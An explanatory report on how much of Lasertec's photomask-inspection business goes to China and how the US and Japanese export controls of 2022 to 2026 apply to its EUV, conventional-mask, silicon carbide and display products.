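# Lasertec's sales to China and the US-led export controls on chipmaking equipment

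## What Lasertec sells and how much of it goes to China

Lasertec, a company in Yokohama, Japan, makes machines for inspecting photomasks. A photomask, or mask, is the patterned plate whose image a chipmaker projects onto a silicon wafer to print one layer of a chip. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and Japan later added its own controls. Estimating what these rules cost Lasertec requires knowing the size of its Chinese business, but the regional breakdown in its accounts groups China with the rest of Asia outside Japan, Korea and Taiwan. That group made up 9.4% of sales in the year to June 2025 and 10.9% in the nine months to March 2026, so customers located in China bring in roughly a tenth of the company's revenue at most.

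### The machines and who could use them

Lasertec's *強みはココ！半導体関連検査装置* (2019), an introduction to its main business, describes the mask blank, from which a mask is made, as a glass plate under a thin metal film that blocks light. The mask maker writes the circuit pattern into the film, and an exposure machine then projects the pattern onto many wafers. A stray particle or broken line on the mask prints at the same spot in every exposure, so one undetected flaw can ruin chips on thousands of wafers. Blank makers, mask makers and chipmakers therefore all inspect for flaws, at different stages of a mask's production and use.

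The finest layers of advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs EUV, so an EUV mask works as a mirror, with the pattern on top of a stack of very thin reflecting layers. A flaw buried in the stack can spoil the reflected image but hardly show up under light of a longer wavelength. Lasertec therefore built machines that inspect with EUV itself, a method called "actinic" inspection. The company's *有価証券報告書* (2024), its annual securities report, dates its first EUV machine for mask blanks to April 2017 and its first for patterned masks, ACTIS, to September 2019, and describes both as the first in the world. A later model, the ACTIS A300, also handles masks for the coming "High-NA" generation of EUV exposure machines, which print finer detail. The ACTIS A200HiT, new in the year to June 2026, inspects three times as fast as the older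 A150, according to Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026).

EUV made Lasertec a much larger company. In FY2019 (July 2018 to June 2019), the last year before ACTIS, sales were 28.8 billion yen, according to Lasertec's *有価証券報告書* (2023). In FY2025 they were 251.5 billion yen.

The MATRICS line inspects patterned masks with longer wavelengths and includes models for older generations of chips. The newest model, the X712, uses a 266-nanometre laser and serves design nodes (the labels for chip generations) from 90 to 250 nanometres and above. Lasertec writes in the *Business Report* that logic, analog, discrete and power devices still use these nodes, and that the X712 can inspect a mask in as little as 22 minutes. Customers at these nodes care about speed and running costs as well as sensitivity. A third line, MAGICS, inspects mask blanks. Its latest model reports the coordinates of each defect,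 which EUV mask makers need to place the pattern around the defects.

Lasertec also sells products other than chip-mask equipment. Morningstar's *Lasertec Corp* page lists inspection machines for silicon carbide wafers, machines for the masks used to make flat-panel displays, and laser microscopes. Silicon carbide is used to make power chips, which have a large market in electric cars.

Chinese chipmakers have little production use for ACTIS, because ASML, the Dutch company that sells EUV exposure machines, has not been able to ship one to China. A research programme might still want ACTIS. The rest of Lasertec's catalogue fits Chinese industry well. China has many plants making mature-node chips, the older and coarser kinds that the X712 serves, as well as a large display industry and a growing group of silicon carbide wafer makers. Blank inspection tools have some use there, because conventional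 masks need blanks too. A tool that is useful in China may still be restricted, since the controls cover some machines that have nothing to do with EUV.

### Sales in the Other Asia line

Lasertec, the parent company in Yokohama, makes the group's sales to China. Its Shanghai subsidiary, set up in June 2017, services machines, and its Taiwanese subsidiary supports sales in China. The subsidiaries therefore have no separate Chinese revenue figures, and the best source is the regional table in the consolidated accounts.

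That table has lines for Japan, Korea, Taiwan, "Asia (Other)", the United States and Europe. Lasertec's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Year Ended June 30, 2025* (2025) gives the FY2024 and FY2025 figures below, and its *Consolidated Financial Results for the Third Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) gives those for the nine-month periods. The rows for April to June 2025 and for the twelve months to March 2026 are calculated from these figures by subtraction and addition.

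| Period | Other Asia (million yen) | Total sales (million yen) | Other Asia share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FY2023 | 15,173 | 152,832 | 9.9% |
| FY2024 | 12,662 | 213,506 | 5.9% |
| FY2025 | 23,615 | 251,477 | 9.4% |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 13,801 | 168,835 | 8.2% |
| April to June 2025 | 9,814 | 82,642 | 11.9% |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 18,463 | 169,539 | 10.9% |
| Twelve months to March 2026 | 28,277 | 252,181 | 11.2% |

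Other Asia's share of sales dropped by four percentage points in FY2024, mostly because sales to other regions grew. Other Asia sales fell by about 17%, while total sales rose by 40%. If total sales had stayed at their FY2023 level, the share would have been 8.3%. The share later rose because Other Asia sales increased by a third in the nine months to March 2026, while total sales were almost the same as a year earlier.

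A single quarter is a poor guide to Lasertec's sales. More than 40% of Other Asia sales in FY2025 came from April to June 2025. In its 2024 securities report, Lasertec warns that some of its machines are so expensive that changing the delivery or acceptance dates of a few can affect a full year's results. A note of 2 November 2026 by the analyst Jing Jie Yu, listed on Morningstar's *6920* page, attributes a shortfall in the company's latest results to timing.

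The *Business Report* gives FY2026 sales of 230,485 million yen but no regional split. Other Asia's sales in the first nine months alone equal 8.0% of that total. To finish the year above 10%, the region needed about 4.6 billion yen in sales between April and June 2026, less than half of its sales in the same quarter of 2025. A full-year share above 10% is therefore likely, but not certain, because the region's sales vary from quarter to quarter.

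The accounts also divide each region's sales by type. Of the 23.6 billion yen in FY2025, semiconductor-related machines made up 17.8 billion, services 3.7 billion and "other products" 2.1 billion. That 2.1 billion was 39% of Lasertec's worldwide sales of "other products". The category presumably includes display mask machines and microscopes, so the large share would fit a region with a large display industry.

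Lasertec's service revenue grew by 35.5% in the nine months to March 2026. It doubled in Korea and rose by about half in Taiwan, but rose by only 9% in Other Asia. A likely explanation is that Korean and Taiwanese customers have growing fleets of EUV machines that need upkeep, and customers in Other Asia mostly do not. This is an inference, because the accounts do not split service revenue by machine.

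### How good a ceiling it is

Lasertec's Singapore subsidiary services machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and the parent services those in the remaining Asian countries. Sales to all of these countries are reported under Other Asia, along with sales to China. Singapore and Malaysia both have substantial chip industries, so their part of Other Asia may be significant. Other Asia made up 10.9% of total sales in the nine months to March 2026, so China's share was at most that much. The table does not show a minimum. If China accounted for half of Other Asia, its share of total sales would be 5.4%.

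Lasertec assigns each sale to a region by the customer's location, so the ceiling holds only for customers located in China. The Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix run plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, and Taiwan's TSMC runs one in Nanjing. If Samsung's head office bought a mask inspection machine and sent it on to Xi'an, the sale could appear under Korea rather than Other Asia.

How often this happens depends on what Lasertec means by "location of the customer". It does not simply assign every sale to the country of the buyer's headquarters. In FY2024 it sold 59.2 billion yen of goods and services to Intel but reported only 44.1 billion yen of sales in the United States. At least 15.1 billion yen of Intel's purchases were therefore recorded in other regions, most likely in Europe, where Intel has a large plant in Ireland. Lasertec may go by the subsidiary that signs the contract or by the site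 that receives the machine. Either way, a purchase made by Samsung's Chinese subsidiary for its own plant would count as Other Asia, so the amount that line misses is probably small. It could still miss a purchase that the Korean parent signs for on that plant's behalf.

Korea and Taiwan accounted for 80.6 billion yen of Lasertec's sales in the nine months to March 2026. If a tenth of that had gone to plants in China, China's share would be 4.8 percentage points higher. A tenth seems high, since Samsung and TSMC make their most advanced chips at home and do not run EUV exposure machines in China.

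Under Japanese disclosure rules, companies show separately any foreign country that accounts for a major part of sales, and they commonly take 10% of consolidated sales as the threshold. Lasertec's table fits that practice, as Korea, Taiwan and the United States each brought in more than 20% of sales in FY2024. The table has no line for China, but for FY2023 to FY2025 this adds no information, because all of Other Asia, which includes China, was below 10%. The missing line could first become informative in FY2026. If Other Asia ends that year above 10% and the annual accounts still show no line for China, that would suggest China alone stayed under the threshold.

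The same arithmetic helps interpret the "China shares" of Lasertec's sales that circulate among investors. Figures of 9.9% for FY2023, 5.9% for FY2024 and 9.4% for FY2025 are for the whole Other Asia line, which also includes Singapore, Malaysia and other markets.

### Three customers, and a comparison with other toolmakers

Lasertec depends far more on three companies than on any one part of Asia. In the next table, the figures for FY2023 and FY2024 come from the 2024 securities report, and those for FY2025 come from ENVALITH, a site that summarises company filings.

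| Share of total sales | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TSMC | 33.9% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Intel | 31.4% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Samsung | 11.7% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| All other customers | 23.0% | 17.4% | 20.6% |

None of the three big customers is Chinese, so Chinese-owned companies accounted for at most the share in the bottom row, 17.4% of sales in FY2024 and 20.6% in FY2025, wherever Lasertec recorded those sales. This limit is looser than the regional one because "all other customers" also includes companies such as Japanese mask makers and Korean memory makers. But it covers purchases that the regional table would not count as sales to China, such as those a Chinese company makes through an affiliate in another country.

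If none of Lasertec's Other Asia sales went to the big three, they made up about a third of its sales to everyone else in FY2024 and 46% in FY2025. China could be one of the most important markets for the part of Lasertec's business that doesn't depend on leading-edge chipmakers. Mature-node masks, silicon carbide and displays are mainly in that part.

Unlike Lasertec, Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, and its big domestic peers got between 40% and 50% of their revenue from China at the peak in 2024, before the share fell back. They sell machines that deposit, etch and clean the layers on a wafer. Every wafer passes through these machines many times, and a mature-node plant needs a lot of them. Mask inspection machines check the mask instead of the wafer, so a few can support a whole plant, and many chipmakers leave the job to an outside mask maker.

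The timing also differs. Lasertec's Other Asia sales fell in FY2024 (July 2023 to June 2024), which covers much of the period when China was buying heavily from Tokyo Electron and its peers. This may be partly because Lasertec often books a sale long after it wins the order. Machines that Chinese customers ordered during the boom could therefore have reached the accounts in FY2025, when Other Asia sales grew by 87%. Even then, the region's share of Lasertec's total sales stayed below a tenth.

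A change in one large customer's spending can be larger than Lasertec's total sales to Other Asia. Samsung's purchases from Lasertec rose by 31.2 billion yen, from 17.9 billion in FY2023 to 49.1 billion in FY2024, which is more than all Other Asia sales in the twelve months to March 2026.

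## The controls of October 2022 to October 2023 and the Lasertec machines they cover

Between October 2022 and October 2023, the United States issued two sets of rules on chipmaking equipment for China, and Japan issued one. The only Lasertec products on the control lists from that year are the machines that inspect EUV masks and EUV mask blanks. The Japanese list, in force since 23 July 2023, matters most to the company because it exports its machines from Japan. The American rules applied to Japanese manufacturers only under certain conditions.

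### The US rule of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, set out the rule of 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Most of the bureau's licence requirements apply only to goods under US jurisdiction. These include anything shipped from the United States, but a machine built in Yokohama has to come under US jurisdiction in some other way for these requirements to apply.

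One way BIS can claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine is through the de minimis rule. BIS adds up the value of the American parts in the machine that would themselves need a licence for China. If they exceed a set share of the machine's value, ordinarily 25%, the rule covers the whole machine. A machine priced at 1 billion yen with 200 million yen of such parts falls below the 25% threshold.

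The other way is a foreign direct product (FDP) rule. Under these rules BIS claims goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. The October 2022 rule created two FDP provisions and widened a third, but none of them covered chipmaking tools as a class:

- The advanced computing provision covers powerful chips, the computers and assemblies that contain them, and some related technology. BIS's introduction to the rule describes a wider provision that includes items used in chip production, but the binding text has no such clause.
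- The supercomputer provision covers any foreign-made item, if made with the specified US technology, that will go into a supercomputer in China or help to build or run one.
- The Entity List provision applies to 28 Chinese organisations on the US list of restricted buyers. They include supercomputing centres, universities, AI companies such as SenseTime and chip designers such as Phytium.

Foreign-made tools could therefore need a US licence only because of who was buying or what the tool was for. The Entity List provision applies when one of the 28 entities is a party to the sale, and also when the item will help to make a component that one of them has ordered. Few of the 28 would want a mask inspection machine, but a chip plant working for one of them might. Lasertec would have needed a US licence to sell to that plant if it knew about the order and had made the machine with the listed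 technology. An older provision worked in the same way for Huawei and its affiliates.

Once a machine was under US jurisdiction, the main restriction was on supplying advanced Chinese chip plants, or fabs. The rule required a licence for any item that the seller knew would help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China making any of the following:

- logic chips (processors and similar) with non-planar, meaning three-dimensional, transistors, or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below
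- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the spacing of its repeating lines)
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, but considered them case by case for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China benefited from this exception.

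The restriction depends on the fab, so it covers old mask inspection models as well as new ones. A seller that did not know what a Chinese fab made still needed a licence for most equipment in the electronics chapter of the US control list. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the restricted fabs. BIS replied in 2023 that it would add companies to the Entity List as it identified them, but that sellers still had to do their own checks.

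A separate clause restricted goods for making chipmaking equipment in China. US regulations class a photomask as equipment, so this clause could cover an inspection machine going to a Chinese mask maker, even if the mask maker served only mature-node fabs. For Lasertec, this restriction was potentially wider than the one on advanced fabs, though it too applied only to machines under US jurisdiction.

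The limits on "US persons" had no such condition. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a US company, or anyone in the United States. From 12 October 2022, US persons needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service any item for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the item was wholly foreign. An American engineer at Lasertec would have needed a licence to repair a machine at such a fab. A Japanese company could comply by giving the work to staff who were not US persons.

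The 2022 rule also added some chipmaking tools to the US control list, but these were for depositing films on wafers, and no entry covered mask inspection. Lasertec could still ship a machine with little US content from Yokohama to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no listed organisation or US person was involved.

### The January 2023 understanding and Japan's own list

In late January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on restricting chipmaking equipment. They published no text, so outsiders can infer its content only from the rules that followed.

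Accounts differ on why Japan tightened its export controls. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, write that Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands for restrictions similar to its own. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) also links the new rules to talks among the three countries about exports to China. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, confirmed the talks but denied that Japan was following the American rule. His answers appear in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on security controls.

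The overlap between the US and Japanese lists suggests coordination. According to CISTEC, one of Japan's deposition entries covers about 95% or more of what the United States had listed in October 2022. Japan also went beyond the US list, adding ten more deposition entries and others for cleaning, etching, lithography and inspection.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports from Japan, issued its ordinance on 23 May 2023, effective two months later. METI's summary lists 23 new categories of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection. The Tom's Hardware article *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* named Lasertec among ten companies that make the listed tools.

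The inspection entry is the last part of Article 6, item 17. Translated into English, it covers equipment designed to inspect mask blanks or patterned masks for machines that manufacture integrated circuits using extreme ultraviolet light.

Under this wording, control depends on the type of mask or blank that the machine is designed to inspect. The wording sets no threshold for sensitivity, speed or price, and it does not mention the light that the machine uses. It clearly covers ACTIS and Lasertec's EUV machine for blanks. It also covers a machine that uses a longer wavelength, if its maker designed it for EUV masks. The opening words of item 17 extend the control to parts and accessories, and the ordinance also covers software designed for using the equipment. Lasertec therefore has to consider licensing for spare parts and software updates as well as for new machines.

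This entry in the English list by Nakagawa and colleagues can mislead because it reads as if Japan had restricted EUV mask blanks themselves. The Japanese text controls equipment for inspecting both blanks and patterned masks.

The list applies to every destination, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The type of licence, however, is different for China. METI offers bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for 42 countries and territories. These are Taiwan, Singapore and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, except Russia and Japan itself. The 42 include Lasertec's largest markets, which are Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

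An exporter to China cannot use those general bulk licences. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, it can apply for a special bulk licence, which covers repeated sales to one customer with whom it has a continuing relationship. Otherwise it needs an individual licence for each export. The procedure depends on the destination, so an ACTIS for a Korean company's plant in China would face the procedure for exports to China, while the same machine for its plant in Korea would not.

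Nishimura said the measure was not an embargo, and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. He also said companies expected a limited effect. That is plausible for Lasertec, because its listed machines had almost no production use in China. It is less clear for makers of deposition or cleaning tools, which Chinese fabs buy in quantity.

METI has since revised the list. Its August 2024 briefing describes new thresholds, effective 8 September 2024, for seven of the equipment entries, but not for EUV mask inspection. The revision also added some scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips. That entry does not cover Lasertec's microscopes because they use lasers.

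### What the United States changed in October 2023

The second American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It abolished the separate list entry of 2022, moved the tools into older entries that other countries also use, and added many new tools. These include inspection equipment designed for EUV mask blanks or patterned EUV masks, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

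Japan therefore acted on EUV mask inspection about four months before the United States. Other American additions also resemble Japanese entries from July, such as equipment for coating wafers with EUV photoresist and for growing silicon-germanium layers. The two governments were building similar lists, regardless of what Nishimura said about following Washington.

The American listing changed little for Lasertec, which already needed METI's permission. The listing requires a licence for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, but only for machines under US jurisdiction. A Japanese-built ACTIS below the 25% content threshold would normally fall outside that jurisdiction. One possible exception is the older National Security FDP rule, which can cover a foreign machine if its category is on the US list for national security reasons and its maker used US technology controlled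 for the same reasons. EUV mask inspection now meets the first condition. Whether ACTIS meets the second depends on how Lasertec designed and built it.

The October 2023 rule allowed US persons working for companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country, including Japan, to carry out most of the activities restricted in 2022 without a licence. An American at Lasertec could therefore service a machine in an advanced Chinese fab, as long as the machine was outside US jurisdiction or had a licence.

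BIS also set the de minimis threshold at 0% for one category of lithography equipment going to advanced fabs, so a single controlled American part would bring the whole scanner under US jurisdiction. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the scanner on its own control list, so an ally could keep the licensing decision by adopting an equivalent control. The ordinary threshold still applied to inspection machines in 2023. The December 2024 rule applied a similar approach to far more equipment.

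BIS also agreed to exclude masks and mask blanks from the clause restricting the making of equipment in China, after a company asked whether it was meant to include masks. After November 2023, an inspection machine under US jurisdiction no longer needed a licence merely because a Chinese company would use it to make masks. BIS warned, however, that a mask could still need a licence if it was going to an advanced fab.

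Under the new licensing policy, BIS would presume approval for some restricted sales if a foreign machine outside US jurisdiction did the same job. A US maker of mask inspection machines, such as KLA, could therefore in principle have cited an unrestricted Lasertec model to support its own license application.

### Sorting the machines

The table sorts Lasertec's products by these rules, before the changes of December 2024.

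| Control status for China | Lasertec products | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled by name | ACTIS; the EUV machine for mask blanks; any MATRICS or MAGICS model designed for EUV masks or blanks; their parts | Japan's inspection entry, whoever the buyer is |
| Controlled only for certain buyers or uses | MATRICS and MAGICS models for conventional masks and blanks | No list entry, but a US licence may apply for an advanced fab or a listed buyer |
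| Free to sell in ordinary trade | Silicon carbide wafer inspection; display mask inspection; laser microscopes | No list entry, and most buyers do not make advanced chips |

Models in the same product line can fall in different rows of the top two. The latest MAGICS model, which gives EUV mask makers the coordinates of defects, is probably in the top row, while an older one for conventional blanks is not. A machine designed for both kinds of mask would most likely count as an EUV machine, since the Japanese entry does not require that it be designed only for EUV masks.

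The middle row matters most for Chinese sales. The MATRICS X712 serves chip generations far from the American thresholds, so Lasertec could sell it to a mature-node fab without a licence. If the same machine had enough US content and went to a site that also made 14-nanometre chips, the seller would need a licence. An ordinary Japanese-built machine with less US content could go to either fab, unless a listed organisation's involvement triggered an FDP provision.

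Silicon carbide machines are in the bottom row because their main customers make wafers for power devices, which are not integrated circuits. A later US entry, as quoted by CISTEC (2026), covers machines that inspect patterned wafers of at least 300 millimetres and can detect defects of 21 nanometres or less, but silicon carbide production mostly uses wafers of 150 or 200 millimetres. A laser microscope would move up a row if it came under US jurisdiction and the buyer was an advanced fab.

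Japanese law also limits Lasertec's freedom to sell to China. Japan tightened its export control list for chip testing and measurement equipment after a proposal described in CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, Japan then overhauled its rules for unlisted goods on 9 October 2025, and the new rules cover some inspection equipment. Exporters of the specified goods must now check whether a buyer might use them for conventional weapons, and apply for a licence if they find grounds for concern. A normal sale to a display or power-chip company should pass this check.

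### Why the ban on EUV inspection cost few sales

Chipmakers need EUV masks only if they have an EUV scanner, and China has none from ASML, the only commercial supplier. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says the US government persuaded the Dutch in July 2019 to cancel the export licence for a scanner meant for SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Lasertec launched ACTIS, its machine for inspecting EUV masks, two months later. ACTIS had therefore never had a production market in China when Japan restricted it in 2023.

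SMIC and other advanced Chinese fabs instead use 193-nanometre scanners and print the finest layers in several exposures. Each exposure needs its own conventional mask, so there are more masks to inspect. Japan's 2023 list covers some of those scanners but not the machines that inspect their masks. Restricting conventional mask inspection machines would therefore threaten more of Lasertec's business in China than the ban on EUV inspection machines did.

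China's own EUV programme could change this. The government's 2015 industrial roadmap set a goal of producing EUV scanners in China before 2030, and CSIS points to a 2022 Huawei patent on EUV lithography as a sign of serious investment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

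A prototype can produce light without a good mask, but printing a working circuit requires blanks and masks with very few defects. The programme therefore probably creates some demand for EUV inspection already, though for a handful of development machines at most, and production in several fabs would require more.

Lasertec could not easily meet that demand. Japan's entry covers masks for any machine that makes chips with EUV, including Chinese scanners. Selling to the scanner's developers could also put Lasertec on the US Entity List. In its 2023 rule, BIS warned that it could list foreign companies for supplying goods used to develop chipmaking equipment in China, even if those goods were outside US jurisdiction. If Chinese EUV scanners reach volume production, Lasertec would start to lose orders because of the ban, and Chinese toolmakers would have a strong reason to develop their own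 inspection machine.

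## The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools and Japan's exemption

In December 2024 the United States issued a rule claiming jurisdiction over most foreign chipmaking equipment going to certain Chinese companies, even if a machine's only link to American technology was one ordinary chip inside it. The rule exempts exporters in 33 countries, including Japan, so a machine that Lasertec ships from Yokohama normally needs no US licence under the new provisions. But the exemption depends partly on where the exporter is, so a spare part that Lasertec's Taiwanese subsidiary ships to China may need one.

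### How a single chip brings a machine under US jurisdiction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the main equipment provisions. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools that depended on US technology in their manufacture or in the chips they contained. The rule added two foreign direct product provisions and two de minimis provisions, and in the cases they cover the usual 25% threshold for American content no longer matters.

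The equipment FDP rule covers a short list of advanced tools, whoever the buyer in China is. The list includes inspection machines for EUV masks and mask blanks, so the rule covers Lasertec's ACTIS.

The footnote 5 FDP rule covers a much wider range of tools, but only for buyers marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gives this mark to companies that it links to China's production of advanced chips. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). Nine of them received the footnote 5 mark, as did seven organisations already on the list, so the rule initially covered 16 buyers.

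The footnote 5 rule covers some older types of tool that BIS otherwise controls only lightly. A MATRICS machine for conventional masks is most likely one of them, since the provision excludes masks and blanks but apparently not the machines that inspect them. The rule also covers sales to other buyers if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a listed organisation is an intermediary or the final user, or that the item will go into equipment the organisation has ordered.

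Both FDP rules also require a link to US technology, and a machine can have one in any of three ways:

- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a foreign plant whose key equipment is itself the product of such technology.
- It contains something that came from such a plant.

The last of these makes the rule broad. Suppose an American company designs an etching machine, a foundry in Taiwan uses it to make a controller chip, and a Japanese supplier puts the chip on a circuit board for Lasertec. An inspection machine with that board meets the test, even if Lasertec used no American technology or parts. BIS presumes that any chip was produced with at least one such US tool, and it counts packaging and testing as production. An exporter that finds a chip in a covered tool has to treat it as a warning sign and resolve the question before shipping. Modern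 inspection machines contain many chips, so nearly all of Lasertec's would meet this test.

The clause on chips covers only those made outside the United States. The two de minimis provisions cover US-origin chips by setting the threshold at zero for a covered tool that contains one. A single American chip worth 1,000 yen therefore brings a machine priced at 1 billion yen under the US controls if the destination or buyer also meets the rule's conditions.

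| Provision | Which tools | Link to the United States | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment FDP rule | Listed advanced tools, including EUV mask and blank inspection | Specified US technology, or a foreign-made chip produced with US tools | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| Equipment de minimis rule | The same tools | One US-origin chip | The same destinations |
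| Footnote 5 FDP rule | Most other chipmaking and chip-testing tools | Specified US technology, or a foreign-made chip produced with US tools | Any transaction involving a footnote 5 organisation |
| Footnote 5 de minimis rule | Other tools in the same part of the US control list | One US-origin chip | A footnote 5 organisation |

### Why Japan is exempt, and how far

The exemption removes the need for a US licence but leaves the machine under US jurisdiction. Under the equipment rule, an exporter in one of the 33 countries needs no licence unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Under the footnote 5 rule, the licence requirements depend on the place of export and the exporter's home country, and none applies to a Japanese company exporting from Japan. Both exemptions also cover the matching de minimis provisions.

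The list of exempt countries includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and most of the rest of Europe, but not Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the governments on the list belong to international export control regimes and have the legal authority to control important tools themselves. That can't be the whole reason, because South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, and the United States may have exempted them to keep their cooperation.

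A country outside the list can still qualify for an exemption from the equipment rule if it controls the same tools and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. Listed countries do not have to meet this condition, so Japan keeps its exemption even if METI approves a sale that BIS would have refused.

BIS expected the whole rule, including new controls on memory chips, to add only 75 licence applications a year, a small number for a rule that covers nearly any tool with a chip in it. This suggests that BIS expected the exemption to cover most foreign shipments, although some sellers may also not apply when they expect a refusal.

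The exemption lifts only the new licence requirements. A machine with more than 25% controlled American content is still under US jurisdiction, and Lasertec would need a US licence to sell it to a listed company. The older FDP provision for Huawei also remains in force. The exemption does not replace Japanese licensing, so an ACTIS for China still needs METI's permission.

How the controls apply to EUV inspection machines is less clear. The equipment rule puts them under US jurisdiction whoever the buyer is, and BIS tells exporters to check separately for requirements based on the buyer and the end use. On a literal reading, an ACTIS shipped from Yokohama to an advanced Chinese fab could still need a US licence under those older requirements. BIS's explanation of the exemption suggests it meant to leave control of such sales to the Japanese government. The question matters little commercially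 while Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners.

BIS can also shorten the list quickly. US law lets it change export controls without advance notice or public comment, and the December 2024 rule took effect the day BIS announced it.

### Two shipments to a listed fab

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese fab with the footnote 5 mark orders a MATRICS machine for conventional masks and later needs a replacement control board for it. The machine and the board both contain chips and have less than 25% controlled American content.

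The machine Lasertec ships from Yokohama is under US jurisdiction because it is a covered type, its chips link it to US technology, and the buyer has a footnote 5 designation. Lasertec does not need a US licence, however, because it is a Japanese company exporting from Japan. The US restriction on supplying advanced fabs does not apply either, because BIS excluded footnote 5 organisations from it to avoid controlling the same sale twice. Conventional mask inspection is not on Japan's list, so Lasertec needs a METI licence only if Japan's rules for unlisted goods require one.

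The replacement board comes from Taiwan. Lasertec's Taiwanese subsidiary owns all of Lasertec China, the service company in Shanghai, according to Lasertec's 2024 securities report. The securities report does not say where spare parts for Chinese customers are shipped from. If the Taiwanese subsidiary exports the board, two clauses could apply:

- A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country off the exempt list needs a licence for nearly the full range of footnote 5 goods.
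- A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country on the list needs a licence only for goods in one newer category, called 3B993.

Lasertec Taiwan fits the wording of both, because its own head office is in Taiwan and its ultimate parent is in Japan. The board needs a US licence if the head office is what counts, but probably not if the parent is, because 3B993 covers tools such as etching machines and wafer inspection machines but not mask inspection. The clause on transfers within China gives some support to the reading based on the parent, since it mentions only the ultimate parent. But BIS used different words for exports, and a cautious company would ask BIS for an opinion or send the board from Yokohama instead.

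This part of the example depends on Taiwan being in US country group A:6, because the two clauses apply to exports from places outside group A:5. South Korea is in A:5, so if the exporter is not Chinese-owned, only goods in 3B993 could need a licence under the footnote 5 rule when exported from there.

The answer would be clearer if some details of the example changed. If the Japanese parent itself were the exporter, even from a warehouse in Taiwan, only the narrower clause would apply. A spare mirror with no electronics might not be under US jurisdiction at all. If Lasertec China had set aside a board in Shanghai for another customer and then gave it to the listed fab, that would count as a transfer within China. Because Lasertec China's ultimate parent is Japanese, the transfer would need a licence only if the board were classified under 3B993.

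Parts for an EUV inspection machine would face a stricter rule. The equipment rule exempts exporters based on their location, so having a Japanese parent does not exempt a company in Taiwan. Lasertec's Taiwanese subsidiary would need a US licence to send a covered part to any buyer in China unless Taiwan had equivalent controls.

The footnote 5 rule applies to physical goods, so a repair visit is not itself a shipment. Lasertec's engineers in Shanghai still have to consider the customer and the machine's history. BIS warns against servicing a tool that may have arrived without a required licence, or one that someone has altered for more advanced work. Other warning signs include a new customer with the same senior engineers as a listed company, and a fab connected by a bridge or tunnel to a building where advanced chips are made. These warnings matter most for goods under US jurisdiction,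 but a supplier with many Chinese customers needs a way to spot the signs.

### US and Japanese changes since 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security later amended and clarified parts of the December 2024 rule in a rule on checks for advanced chips. The example above uses the original text of the December 2024 rule.

A larger change came in September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold at least 50%. The list had traditionally covered only the organisations named on it, so a separate subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. BIS suspended the new affiliates rule for one year from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. The rule came back into force on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

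For Lasertec, the affiliates rule would mainly mean more checking of who owns its customers. A conventional machine shipped from Yokohama would keep the Japanese exemption even if the buyer belonged to a footnote 5 company. But a part from Taiwan, or a machine with a lot of American content, could need a licence because of that ownership.

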